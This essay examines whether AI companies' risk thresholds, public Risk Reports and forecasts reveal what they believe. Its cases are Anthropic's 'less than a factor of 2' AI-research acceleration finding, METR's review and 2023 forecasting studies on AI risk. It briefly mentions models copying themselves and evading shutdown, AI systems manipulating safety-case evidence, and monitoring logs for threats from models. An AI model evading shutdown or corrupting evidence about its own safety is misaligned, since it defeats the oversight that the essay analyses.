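Mowshowitz (2026) concluded in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that, to justify his strategy as a whole, Amodei has to think a company can reduce the risks to an acceptable level by working very carefully and being moderately cautious. Amodei writes that "with the right choices" people can make the risks very small. Six weeks of extra work makes sense to somebody who believes that, but would look almost pointless to somebody who thought alignment needed decades.

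Amodei said Anthropic would stop if it no longer believed AI could be built safely, and he didn't make this conditional on competitors stopping too. His statement sounds more like the 2023 promise than anything in version 3.0 does. But people outside Anthropic can't test whether the company still holds that belief, and Amodei didn't say what evidence would change his mind.

Lifland estimates that the six-week delay in pretraining will do little to slow AI down, because Anthropic's other research continues in the meantime. The AI Futures Project's model suggests that it will postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though he thinks this is slightly too low. Anthropic is also experimenting with a 14-day wait before it uses a new frontier model for AI research. If it kept that up while AI takes over the research, the model predicts that full automation of AI research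 would arrive about two weeks later. The 14-day wait would probably slow dangerous AI several times as much as the six-week delay, so the length of each pause is a misleading measure of Anthropic's caution.

Amodei and Lifland may both be right about the six weeks, because they measure different things. Six weeks is a lot for a company to lose in a close race, while two or three days is almost nothing to someone who wants years to solve alignment. The delay is therefore fairly good evidence that Anthropic will give up some of its lead for better security, but poor evidence that it wants dangerous capabilities to arrive much later.

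## Does attaching consequences to a threshold make reports about it less candid?

When crossing a threshold has consequences, the people who report on it have a reason to deny that a model has crossed it, and unclear tests make the denial easy to defend. It is hard to tell how much this has distorted companies' reports. Karnofsky has described heavy pressure of this kind inside Anthropic, but he doesn't think it led to unreasonable decisions. In 2026 Anthropic expressed more confidence in public than in private that it was below one of its thresholds, although crossing it no longer meant a pause.

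### What honesty costs a forecaster

A forecaster whose pay depends only on accuracy has no reason to mislead anyone. Suppose she reports a probability r that a model has reached a trigger, and everyone later finds out whether it had. Under the Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950, she loses (1 − r)² if it had and r² if it hadn't. If she actually believes the probability is p, her expected loss is

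p(1 − r)² + (1 − p)r² = (r − p)² + p(1 − p).

She can't change the second term, and the first is zero when r equals p, so she does best by reporting what she believes. Statisticians call a rule with this property a proper scoring rule.

Now suppose her employer multiplies these losses by 100, and if she reports 50% or more, she also has to stop work, which loses her another 4. If she reports just under 50%, she loses about 25 whatever the truth is.

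| What she believes | Expected loss if she reports it | Expected loss if she reports just under 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 24 + 4 = 28 | 25 |
| 70% | 21 + 4 = 25 | 25 |
| 80% | 16 + 4 = 20 | 25 |

If her belief is anywhere from 50% to 70%, she gains by reporting just under 50%. Above 70%, she is better off telling the truth and stopping work. If she lost more than 25 by stopping, she would report just under 50% even if she were certain the model had reached the trigger.

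A "reached" report is therefore more credible than a "not reached" report, because staff had a reason not to make it. Suppose that in unclear cases, staff believe the model has reached the trigger half the time, report "not reached" in 60% of those cases, and otherwise report what they believe. Then 37.5% of the "not reached" reports come from staff who believe the model has reached it.

The score works only if somebody eventually learns the answer. For many AI triggers nobody does, so even a minor consequence may be enough to change the report. This can happen without anyone lying. If five defensible methods put the acceleration of AI research at 1.6, 1.8, 1.9, 2.1 and 2.4 times, and the threshold is 2, a team that would rather carry on can find good reasons to prefer one of the first three, and its members may sincerely believe them.

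In a company, the people who make the estimate may also work for the people who would have to stop. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version in force since 8 July, the company's own experts draft each Risk Report. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer then decide whether the assessment is adequate and what the company should do next. Staff can report breaches of the policy anonymously, and at least 200 employees must see the report without redactions. (Until July, everyone with regular clearance had to see it.)

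### Pressure at Anthropic, and the safeguards of May 2025

Under Anthropic's earlier policy, if the company found that it couldn't rule out a dangerous capability, it could have to adopt expensive safeguards or, at the higher levels, pause. Karnofsky says this created heavy pressure to declare that models lacked the relevant capabilities. He adds that he doesn't think anyone made unreasonable judgments.

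He has a stake in both parts of his testimony. He used the pressure as one argument for removing the pause commitment, and his financial interest in the company gives him a reason to say that its decisions were sound. But he was well placed to see what happened, and people seldom volunteer that their employer's safety assessments were under pressure.

Anthropic did report an unwelcome answer in May 2025, when it could no longer show that its models posed a low risk of helping novices make weapons. It activated its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) safeguards, which included the filters on dangerous requests, rewards for outsiders who found jailbreaks, and stronger security.

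This was probably easier to report because Anthropic only had to say that it could no longer show its model was safe enough, not that the model was dangerous. It could also keep training and selling models while it met the requirement, which Karnofsky doubted would be possible at the next level. Anthropic's candour in May 2025 is therefore weak evidence that it would have been equally candid if reporting had meant pausing.

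A company can also relieve the pressure by changing what a safeguard has to do. Earlier that month, Anthropic had narrowed the ASL-3 security standard so that it no longer covered sophisticated insiders. It argued that people were more likely to get unguarded access to a model through a jailbreak than by stealing it, and that few employees could steal it. The argument may well be right, but someone who read only that the safeguards were active would not have known that the standard had just become easier to meet.

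The safeguards also had a gap until April 2026, because the filters against biological weapons didn't run on contractors' 133 million conversations with the models, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Anthropic disclosed this itself in August 2026.

### When has AI doubled the pace of AI research?

Anthropic's threshold for automated research is met if a model could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or if there is a "dramatic acceleration" in AI progress. The second condition caused the dispute.

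For the second, Anthropic must "observe or expect" progress in AI capabilities at double the baseline rate. The baseline is either the rate Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI or the fastest rate it has seen without such help over at least three generations of models, whichever is faster. Automation, rather than more staff or computing power, must also plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling. Finally, progress must look likely to accelerate further if the trend continues.

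Doubling the rate means making two years' progress in one. In Anthropic's example, computing power and the efficiency of algorithms each triple in a normal year, for a combined ninefold gain. At double the rate, that ninefold gain would happen twice in a year, for an 81-fold gain.

Anthropic revised this definition on 8 July 2026, a week before the end of the period its next Risk Report would cover. It had considered the case where AI makes progress much faster than it would otherwise be, but the overall pace stays level or falls. For example, progress might have slowed to half its old pace without AI, and AI might restore it. AI would then have doubled the pace compared with a world without it, but this doesn't count under the revised wording. Anthropic said the threshold is meant to detect the beginning of dramatic recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI faster and faster,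 and admitted that this had been difficult to define.

This is a sensible reason, and Anthropic published it. But the revision also made the threshold harder to reach just before the company had to say whether it had done so. The revision probably didn't decide the later argument, because the best evidence showed that progress had sped up. Still, as with the April change, outsiders can't easily tell whether Anthropic was clarifying the threshold or avoiding it.

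### "Less than a factor of 2"

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published on 14 August, covers the period to 15 July and includes the new definition in its opening list of changes. Claude wrote a "large majority" of the code that went into Anthropic's products, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026). Anthropic said AI was making its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast.

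The private version was less certain. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that this version's central estimate was just below 2, and that Anthropic thought the estimate was more likely to be too high than too low. But Anthropic added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".

METR saw the private version and calculated from its figures that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97 times. METR thought "roughly 2" would have been more informative than "less than 2". The difference between 1.97 and 2 is 1.5%, far smaller than the uncertainty in any of these estimates. "Less than 2" could also describe an acceleration of 1.2.

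In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold by 15 July. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, reports that most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking they hadn't.

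So Anthropic's answer in August matched what most of the informed people believed, but the public version concealed how close the figure was to 2. A regulator who heard "less than 2" might reasonably have put the matter aside for a year, but would have asked for the next measurement after hearing "1.97, and plausibly above 2".

The word "expect" makes the August answer harder to defend. If Anthropic was at 1.97 in July and expected its next models to speed up research even slightly more, it should arguably have expected a doubling, and expecting one was enough to meet the threshold. Anthropic could reply that it thought the 1.97 figure was too high, or that the pace might level off. By November it was relying on the "expect" part of the definition.

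### What METR found in October

METR also carried out a broader investigation. From 12 August to 29 October, Anthropic gave it benchmark scores for unreleased models, internal training data and interviews with researchers. Most of the METR staff involved concluded that, for well-specified tasks, Anthropic's models were probably getting better by October at around double their pace from March 2024 to October 2025. They said that a figure of 1.3 or 3 times wouldn't have surprised them. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) summarized this for the public as Anthropic developing AI around twice as quickly as a year earlier.

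The main public evidence was an index combining many benchmarks. Since October 2025, Anthropic's models had improved on it at about 1.9 times their previous rate (confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Different assumptions about task difficulty gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of them fitted the data about equally well. Anthropic had also progressed rather slowly before late 2025, which could exaggerate the later acceleration. Someone who wanted an estimate above 2, or one below it, could have reached it without doing anything improper.

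METR also had to judge how much of the acceleration was due to AI. It thought other factors had probably played a large part in late 2025, but that by October 2026 AI accounted for roughly 80% of the increase. Both METR and Anthropic were very uncertain about this, and Anthropic's staff had no consensus.

In informal Slack polls, Anthropic's staff estimated, on average, that their best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. This needn't contradict METR's much lower figure, because doubling researchers' productivity doesn't double progress. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates that researchers would have to work roughly four to nine times as fast to double progress.

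Ajeya Cotra works at METR but didn't take part in the investigation or see the unredacted version. From what was public, she concluded that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. She was writing in November about evidence that ran to October, so her conclusion doesn't contradict the researchers who leaned against the threshold having been crossed as of July.

Outsiders can't check much of this. The nonprofit METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR was allowed to say where a redaction mattered. It said readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

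### Three filings and a system card

At the same time, Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, and it described its progress in documents for investors. It revised its account twice in about two weeks. The third version came on 10 November, and the system card (a published safety assessment) for its new model, Claude Mythos 5.2, is dated the day before. Zinner compared these documents.

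| Date in 2026 | Document | What Anthropic told readers about acceleration |
|---|---|---|
| 26 October | First filing | It might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards |
| 2 November | First amendment | It had failed to notice one in time before, and "may imminently meet" the threshold |
| 9 November | Mythos 5.2 system card | This model hadn't met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain" |
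| 10 November | Second amendment | It had met the threshold, judging by its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models |

The last two statements are compatible because one is about a single model and the other is about where the company's research is going. Anthropic can believe that no existing model meets the threshold and still expect progress to double. In the second amendment, it also removed the sentence "We have not designated any of our current models as exceeding this threshold".

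It makes sense to count expectations because benchmarks measure models after researchers have built them, so by the time a faster trend is visible, the research that caused it is months old. A company that waited for proof would keep finding out too late, and Anthropic admitted this had already happened. But a decision based on expectations is even harder to check than one based on results. Anthropic didn't say which future models it had in mind, how much it expected them to speed up progress, or when, and METR couldn't disclose Anthropic's forecasts for future models.

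Zinner found no separate announcement of the determination in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page, where most people interested in AI safety would look before reading an amended prospectus. Anthropic did say in the filing that it was still assessing the data and would publish more.

### What did the determination require?

The determination didn't require Anthropic to stop anything under the July 2026 policy, but it probably would have forced a pause under the 2025 policy, if Karnofsky is right about the security Anthropic would have needed.

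Under the policy, Anthropic plans to respond to this threshold by funding ambitious research into security against the best-equipped attackers. It will also keep logs of all critical AI development and use AI to search them for threats from employees or models. It will test its models' alignment systematically and publish the results in Risk Reports, which outsiders will review. However, Anthropic says in a footnote that this list only summarises commitments from elsewhere. Much of the list therefore applied whether or not Anthropic had announced that it had met the threshold.

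Anthropic recommends much more for the industry as a whole, but doesn't promise to meet those standards alone. It says a developer at this level should be able to argue strongly that even a malicious chief executive couldn't use its models to cause a catastrophe. The developer should also allow for the possibility that AI systems have manipulated the evidence for its safety case, since by then they may be doing much of the analysis.

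Two other provisions depend on whether Anthropic has a "highly capable" model, meaning one it concludes has crossed this threshold. If a Risk Report covers such a model and is so heavily redacted that readers can't judge its conclusions, an outside organisation must review the report. But Anthropic's determination was about what it expected, and it still didn't consider Mythos 5.2 to have met the threshold. It could argue that it has no highly capable model yet and so doesn't have to seek this review, although METR was already reviewing its work voluntarily.

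The other provision is the appendix on competitors, which commits Anthropic to delay while it is in the lead. This commitment applies when the company "will imminently develop" a highly capable model, so expecting to develop one may be enough to trigger it. But Anthropic would also need a clear lead, which it seldom has if Amodei is right about how close the race is. We can't tell whether the determination played any part in the training delay he announced on 30 November.

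### Why did Anthropic sound surer in public?

Honest uncertainty explains Anthropic's conclusion in August fairly well. If its best estimate was just under 2, and it thought even that was probably too high, "less than a factor of 2" was a fair description of what it believed. But uncertainty doesn't explain why Anthropic discussed the doubt at greater length in private, because being uncertain is a reason to publish the doubt.

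Confidentiality could explain why so much evidence was missing. Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to go faster. Even a company that cared only about safety would worry about this, since faster competitors would bring the danger sooner. Anthropic's policy also allows redactions to protect intellectual property. Yet it is hard to see how the sentence "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2" could help a competitor build anything. At most, the competitor would learn how fast Anthropic was moving, and the public version already gave a rough idea of that.

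A strategic motive better explains the missing sentence. Anthropic would have faced headlines and awkward questions if it had said in August that it might have crossed its own threshold for runaway progress. Writing "less than 2" let Anthropic avoid both without stating anything it believed to be false. There is no direct evidence that anyone at Anthropic reasoned this way, and someone who only wanted a clear summary might have written the same thing.

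Anthropic's later behaviour also doesn't look like a sustained attempt to hide the acceleration. It gave METR more access than METR had expected, knowing that METR would publish its conclusions. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) points out that in September Anthropic put the speed-up at 1.5 times or more in another model's system card. Mowshowitz wasn't surprised by METR's findings, because the companies had been saying for some time that progress was speeding up. But he still wanted fewer redactions, and he supported a proposal for Congress to subpoena Anthropic for the rest.

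Legal liability may explain the change of tone between August and November. American law lets investors sue over misleading statements or important omissions in a share-offering document. A needless warning costs a company little, while a missing one may cost it a great deal. If a missing warning cost 100 times as much as a needless one, a lawyer would want a warning about anything with more than about a 1% chance of being true. Such a lawyer would add a phrase like "may imminently meet", so the phrase alone is weak evidence of how likely Anthropic thought the event was.

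The statement of 10 November is better evidence because Anthropic said it had made a determination, and saying so falsely would have misled investors. But Anthropic had less reason than usual to keep quiet. METR had published its findings five days earlier, so a denial would have been harder to defend. Some investors might also be pleased to hear that a company's research was speeding up. Amodei had been calling since September for the industry to slow down, partly because AI was increasingly building its own successors, so the determination supported his case.

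Liability explains the August wording less well because the Risk Report wasn't an offer of shares. Still, a company preparing an offering has reason to be careful about everything it publishes. The most likely explanation is that Anthropic believed it was just below the threshold, withheld most of the evidence to protect its research, and chose the simpler and more comfortable way of describing a very close call.

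### Have softer consequences made reports more candid?

Softer consequences should make the forecaster more candid. If she lost 0.25 instead of 4 when work stopped, she would misreport the probability only if she believed it was between 50% and 55%. Anthropic also softened its consequences in February 2026, when it withdrew its commitment to pause.

Anthropic has shown some signs of greater candour since then. In the August report, it raised its rating of the risk of catastrophe from misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". It also disclosed the long gap in its filters and an unreleased model that it had no plans to sell. Mowshowitz (2026) had been sceptical of these reports, but in *Anthropic Risk Report* he decided he had been wrong. He thought Anthropic was revealing a lot of alarming information that it didn't have to disclose, provided it wasn't silently leaving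 out the worst. In November, Anthropic said that it had met a threshold which would probably have forced it to pause under the old policy. Saying so would very likely have been harder if it had meant halting training in the middle of a share offering.

But the first Risk Report under the new policy, in February, was not very rigorous. METR (2026) agreed that there was very little risk of Claude Opus 4.6 causing a catastrophe by automating research, but judged that Anthropic's evidence didn't establish this. Anthropic had relied partly on a staff survey with a small sample and overly coarse questions. It had also counted one missing answer as a "no", which was probably a slip but favoured the conclusion Anthropic wanted. METR accepted the conclusion because of other evidence, including its own tests. It also complained that Anthropic had overlooked the danger of AI greatly speeding up research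 before it could fully automate it, a possibility the August report then had to address.

Anthropic may also have become more candid for reasons unrelated to the pause. It had to publish regular Risk Reports for the first time, METR was reading the private versions, and the share offering brought new legal duties. In the forecaster's model, METR's access has much the same effect as a higher penalty for inaccuracy, because it makes an inaccurate report more likely to be discovered. All these changes happened within nine months, so nobody can say how much each contributed.

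Companies also sometimes speak up despite hard consequences. OpenAI did so about Astra in August 2026, although this meant pausing some work. But the breach at Hugging Face was still recent, and concealing another danger could have been ruinous.

The Anthropic case shows that a company can declare that it has crossed one of its own thresholds, and that removing the threat of a pause doesn't by itself make its public wording match its private wording. The case can't show what Anthropic would have reported if it had kept the old policy. It might have made the same determination and paused, or it might have kept finding that the best estimate was 1.97.

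If the consequences are so soft that a company loses nothing by reporting that a model has crossed a threshold, it has less reason to lie, but its report protects nobody unless someone else acts on it. Anthropic's next Risk Report is due by mid-February 2027. If Anthropic decides by then that one of its models is highly capable, it won't be able to publish a heavily redacted report without an outside review.

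## Would asking for forecasts reveal beliefs better?

Forecasts usually reveal more about people's beliefs than commitments do, because a forecaster has to state the probabilities that a commitment leaves out. But a forecast takes very little effort to make, and nobody has to act on it. A commitment that included forecasts would be harder to fake than either one alone, though companies have good reasons not to publish one.

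### Eight weeks of arguing about AI risk

In spring 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how people make predictions, brought together 22 people who disagreed strongly about AI. It wanted to find out which events before 2030 would change their minds. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues published the results in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024).

The eleven sceptics were nine superforecasters (people with excellent records of predicting world events) and two subject experts. The eleven concerned participants were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the field. Staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that paid for the study, recommended many of them. Over eight weeks, the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the study and the median concerned participant spent 31. They argued on a forum and in video calls, where each had to summarise the other's view.

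The main question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning human extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. At the start, the median sceptic put the chance at 0.10% and the median concerned participant at 25%. Eight weeks later, the figures were 0.12% and 20%. Six concerned participants had lowered their forecasts, but three of them attributed this to how governments and the public were responding to AI rather than to anything the sceptics had said. Misunderstanding doesn't explain the gap well, since each group could summarise the other's best arguments.

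The forecasts did show where the two groups disagreed. Both thought AI would probably outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant domains by 2100 (the sceptics' median probability was 90%, the concerned group's 88%). In the decision model's terms, they agreed about q but disagreed about h. If only AI of this kind could cause the catastrophe, the medians imply a conditional risk of about 0.13% for the sceptics and 23% for the concerned group.

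Much of that difference is about timing. Concerned participants gave a median date of 2045 for AI displacing humans as the main force shaping the future, and sceptics gave 2450. The two groups gave similar chances of AI doing severe harm over the next thousand years, 40% for the concerned group and 30% for the sceptics.

### How do you find a question that would change someone's mind?

Participants and researchers came up with about 250 ideas. The researchers turned the best into 33 questions, which people had about ten minutes each to answer, and then wrote more careful versions of the most promising ones for hour-long forecasts. Participants estimated how likely each event was and how likely a catastrophe would be if it happened. The researchers then calculated the chance of catastrophe if the event didn't happen.

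In the study's example, Alice puts the chance of catastrophe at 20%. She thinks there is a 35% chance that AI will copy itself and avoid shutdown by 2030, and she would raise her forecast to 28% if that happened. Her two possible forecasts, weighted by their probabilities, must average 20%, so she would lower her forecast to 15.7% if it didn't.

The researchers then scored each question by its value of information, which is how much the answer should reduce a person's uncertainty. Dai, Piao and colleagues (2026), in *CruxBench*, write this score as

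H(p) − e × H(p₁) − (1 − e) × H(p₀),

where p is the person's forecast now, e is the chance of the event, and p₁ and p₀ are her forecasts if it does and doesn't happen. H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty that is highest at 50% and zero when someone is sure. Alice's question would remove about 2% of her uncertainty, which made it about as good as the concerned group's better questions. A crystal ball would remove all of it.

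A second score, the value of discrimination, measures how much closer two people should expect their views to be once they both know the answer to a question. The top question by this score was whether METR or a similar group would conclude by the end of 2030 that the best AI models could work out how to copy themselves, acquire resources and evade shutdown "in the wild". It would do the most to reduce disagreement for 49 of the 121 possible pairings of a sceptic with a concerned participant, compared with seven for the runner-up.

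Blake and Yael (not their real names) were the median pair for this question.

| | Blake, sceptic | Yael, concerned | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of catastrophe now | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 |
| Chance that the evaluators find these abilities | 15% | 31.5% | |
| Chance of catastrophe if they do | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 |
| Chance of catastrophe if they don't | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 |

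The researchers combined the pair's two estimates into a 22% chance that the evaluators would find these abilities. Weighted by that chance, the average future gap is about 21.7 points. On the logarithmic scale that Rosenberg and colleagues used, the question removes 5.35% of the disagreement, which they translated into a gap of 21.48 points. By either method, one of the best questions from eight weeks of work would narrow the gap by only about one point.

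There is a logical reason for such small effects, which is that a person's forecast today should equal the average of the forecasts she expects to make later. Someone at 0.1% can't consistently expect more than a one-in-ten chance of ever reaching 1%. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* adds that if a single question could settle a large disagreement, people would probably already disagree less. AI models have also struggled to find informative questions. Dai and colleagues had eight models propose them for 293 prediction markets, and the best only narrowly beat a baseline that used random timing, though newer models may do better.

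### Do beliefs meet at a trigger?

The METR question is close to a real trigger, since Anthropic's 2023 policy had one for models that showed early signs of copying themselves. If a model reached it, Blake and Yael would disagree more about the danger, and the gap between them would grow from 23 points to 30. They would move closer only if no evaluator found these abilities, because Yael would then be less worried.

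A trigger therefore helps people agree on what to do more than on how dangerous AI is. If evaluators found these abilities, the median sceptic's forecast would rise tenfold, to 1%, while the median concerned participant's would be 25%. The forecasts would still be far apart, but a 1% chance of extinction may justify very expensive safeguards. One sceptic wrote that "for us a 1% risk is a high risk". Blake would barely change his forecast, so he might refuse a safeguard that the median sceptic would accept.

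People can also draw opposite conclusions from the same trigger. Some concerned participants said the finding would make them less worried, because it would show that evaluators were catching dangers in time. Others would be more worried because powerful AI would seem closer.

Who announces the result also matters. For each group, the most informative question about events before 2030 was whether people it already trusted would change their minds. If three of five named alignment researchers halved their estimates of the risk, the median concerned participant would lower their own forecast to 6%, while the median sceptic wouldn't change theirs.

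These are the views of 22 people who were chosen because they disagreed, and they were collected when GPT-4 was new. Later work hasn't shown which group to trust about 2100. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* examines a larger tournament from 2022, in which the same disagreement had appeared. Superforecasters and experts performed about equally well on 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025.

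A later round of forecasts about biology produced some agreement. In the institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters saw one another's forecasts and the results of a randomised trial of whether AI helps people with laboratory work. Their estimates of biological risk then moved into a notably narrower range. The trial measured something close to what they were forecasting, and nobody has made a comparable measurement for human extinction.

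### What does a conditional forecast add?

A conditional forecast gives the chance of harm if something happens and the chance if it doesn't. Readers can learn from a commitment what its author will do if the trigger occurs, but not how much more dangerous the world would then be or how much the safeguard would help.

For its 2025 paper *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 46 experts and 22 leading forecasters to estimate the risk of a human-caused epidemic killing more than 100,000 people in 2028.

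| Situation | Median expert's estimate for the year |
|---|---|
| No condition | 0.3% |
| AI matches a top team of virologists on a test of solving laboratory problems | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, but with protection against jailbreaks and compulsory screening of DNA orders | 0.4% |

The last two rows give h and r for a single year. The conditional risk is 1.25%, and the safeguards remove 0.85 percentage points of it, or 68%. The companies' frameworks give neither number for their own triggers. An AI company couldn't achieve the whole forecast reduction alone, because part of it depends on a law for companies that sell DNA.

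Conditional forecasts can be useful even when the forecasters are wrong about timing. Most participants expected AI to match the virologists only after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 model had done so by April 2025. That made the 0.3% figure outdated, but readers could see from the second row that, by the experts' own reasoning, the risk was nearer 1.5%.

But readers can easily mistake a conditional forecast for a claim about cause and effect. In the 2023 study, the median concerned participant put the chance of catastrophe at 9% if countries enforced an international pause of at least six months by 2030, and the study's median without one was 21.75%. Rosenberg and colleagues believe most participants were describing everything they would infer about a world in which the event had happened. A world that could agree on a pause would probably be better at managing AI in other ways too, so the gap doesn't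 show that participants thought the pause itself would cut the risk by more than half. An author who wants to say what a safeguard achieves has to estimate its effect separately.

### A forecast costs little

A company could publish a 40% chance of reaching a trigger next year and staff its safety teams as if the chance were 1%. Scoring rules are little help here, because they can test a conditional forecast only for the choice the company makes. If it adds the safeguards, nobody finds out what would have happened without them. Even the part that can be tested is hard to judge when the risk is 0.4% a year, because most years will pass without an epidemic whether the forecast was good or bad.

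A forecast also leaves out what its author would do about the risk. Two people who both say 1% may disagree about whether a long pause is worthwhile. One sceptic in the 2023 study thought governments should respond the same way to a 1% chance of 60% of humanity dying as to a 25% chance. You could have guessed that from a commitment, but not from the sceptic's forecast.

### Can outsiders supply the missing probability?

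Outsiders can forecast when a company will report reaching a threshold, even if the company won't forecast it itself. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* describes a survey in which 421 people predicted whether OpenAI would raise the risk levels in its Preparedness Framework during 2025. The median forecaster put the chance at 60% for cyberattacks and 65% for model autonomy, and OpenAI raised both levels. The forecasters gave only a 30% chance for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, but OpenAI raised that level too. They gave a 40% chance for persuasion, but OpenAI removed that category in April, so that forecast couldn't be scored.

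These are forecasts of what a company will announce, so they combine the chance that a model reaches a level with the chance that the company reports it. Some respondents expected OpenAI to under-report. In October 2026, the forecasting service FutureSearch (2026) gave about a 31% chance that Google DeepMind would report crossing one of its thresholds for AI research by the end of 2027. If Google DeepMind would report a real crossing 80% of the time and would never report a false one, the chance of a crossing is about 39%.

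Google DeepMind's framework gives no date for the trigger, so this forecast helps anyone planning for it. But it reveals only what FutureSearch believes. If Google DeepMind privately thought the chance was 90%, the forecast wouldn't show it.

### How to write a commitment that discloses more

Anthropic publishes some forecasts in its roadmap. It gives target dates for safety goals and often states how confident it is of meeting them. The results below come from its *Previous goals* (2026).

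| Goal | Stated confidence | Target | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report on how long to keep customers' data | High | 1 April 2026 | Finished 29 March |
| Start one to three ambitious security projects | High | 1 April 2026 | Done by 2 April |
| Find jailbreaks automatically, at least as well as outside bounty hunters | Moderate | 1 January 2027 | Finished 6 October 2026 |
| Check training and models against the company's written principles for Claude | High for some parts, moderate for others | 1 October 2026 | Retired 19 October, with less testing than planned |

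Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* (2026) also has a dated list of changes, usually with reasons, which can reveal more about the company's beliefs than its goals do. In May, for example, the company disclosed a belief about timelines when it explained why it had postponed part of a security project from 15 May to 30 September. It said that it had moved staff to more urgent work, and that it doubted isolated networks would be feasible in the next one to two years, "when powerful AI may be developed".

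But "moderate confidence" could mean 50% or 80%, so readers can't check whether Anthropic is usually right. Its confidence is also about finishing its own work, not about when its models will become dangerous. On that subject it uses an even vaguer word, calling it "plausible, as soon as early 2027" that its AI could automate or dramatically accelerate the work of top research teams.

Suppose an invented company, Kite, publishes this: "If one of our models can help a novice make a biological weapon, we will add strong safeguards before releasing it." Kite could disclose much more by writing the following.

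| Part | Kite's new text |
|---|---|
| Trigger | At least 10% of novices using our model succeed in a laboratory trial with a harmless virus. |
| Probability | On 1 January 2027, we put the chance that one of our models reaches this by the end of 2028 at 40%. |
| Risk | Releasing such a model without safeguards would add 1 percentage point to the chance of an epidemic killing 100,000 people in the following year. With safeguards, it would add 0.2 points. |
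| What we will do alone | We will delay release by up to six months to add the safeguards, even if this costs us $400 million. |
| What we will do if others join | If our three largest competitors accept the same rule, we will delay for as long as the safeguards take. |
| Judge | A named university laboratory will run the trial and publish its verdict within 30 days. |
| Revisions | We will publish every change with the old wording, the date and our reason, and say whether it weakens the commitment. |

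Kite has now separated its beliefs from its values. It thinks the safeguards would prevent 0.8 points of risk, or 800 deaths on average, and it will pay $400 million for them, so it must value preventing a death at $500,000 or more. A critic can say that this is too little, or accept the figure and argue that the safeguards won't work that well. Under the old text, Kite and the critic could have argued without noticing which of these points they disagreed on.

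The new text also makes an insincere forecast easier to spot. If the safeguards take a year to build and Kite has hired nobody to build them by early 2028, its spending is inconsistent with its 40% forecast. Kite also says what it will do alone, so readers won't have to guess, as Anthropic's readers did in 2023, whether it would stop if its competitors carried on.

The named laboratory matters because a company and its readers can disagree even about whether something has already happened. In September 2026, OpenAI announced that it had built an "automated research intern". FutureSearch estimated only a 43% chance that this met its definition of the milestone, partly because people disagree about what counts as autonomous.

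### Why a company might refuse

A dated forecast would tell Kite's competitors roughly when it expects its next big advance. Anthropic redacts parts of its roadmap to protect its intellectual property and to avoid helping attackers. Kite could give its forecast to the laboratory now and publish it a year later. Readers could then check what Kite had believed, but too late to help anyone deciding today whether to trust Kite.

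Kite's lawyers would have a stronger objection. If an attack happened, the victims' lawyers could quote Kite's own estimate that releasing the model would make one more likely. In California, Kite might also be fined for breaking a promise that it didn't have to make so precise. A law requiring these estimates from every large developer would at least keep the most candid company from being the only one exposed to these legal risks. But it would also give every company a reason to underestimate the risk, which is a problem with risk thresholds too.

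The numbers could also look more exact than they are. *Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk*, from the Georgetown University research centre CSET, argues that uncertainty about AI comes mostly from ignorance rather than randomness, so a single probability isn't always the best way to express it. Its example is a die with a star on one side and possibly on three others. The chance of rolling a star is at least 1/6 and at most 4/6, and any single number would hide how little we know. Kite could likewise write "between 15% and 60%". That would still distinguish it from a company that thinks the trigger is nearly impossible, although a range as wide as 1% to 99% would tell readers almost nothing.

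Finally, Kite could lose allies over the numbers. Blake and Yael could sign the same promise about models that copy themselves, but neither would sign the other's forecast. They could each attach their own numbers to the shared promise, which would preserve most of what Sunstein valued in agreements that leave the reasons open. Companies might find this harder than individuals. A company that forecast 0.2% when a competitor forecast 30% would have to explain the difference to its staff and to reporters, and might decide not to sign. A government that mainly wants every company to adopt the safeguard may sensibly accept a text without numbers.
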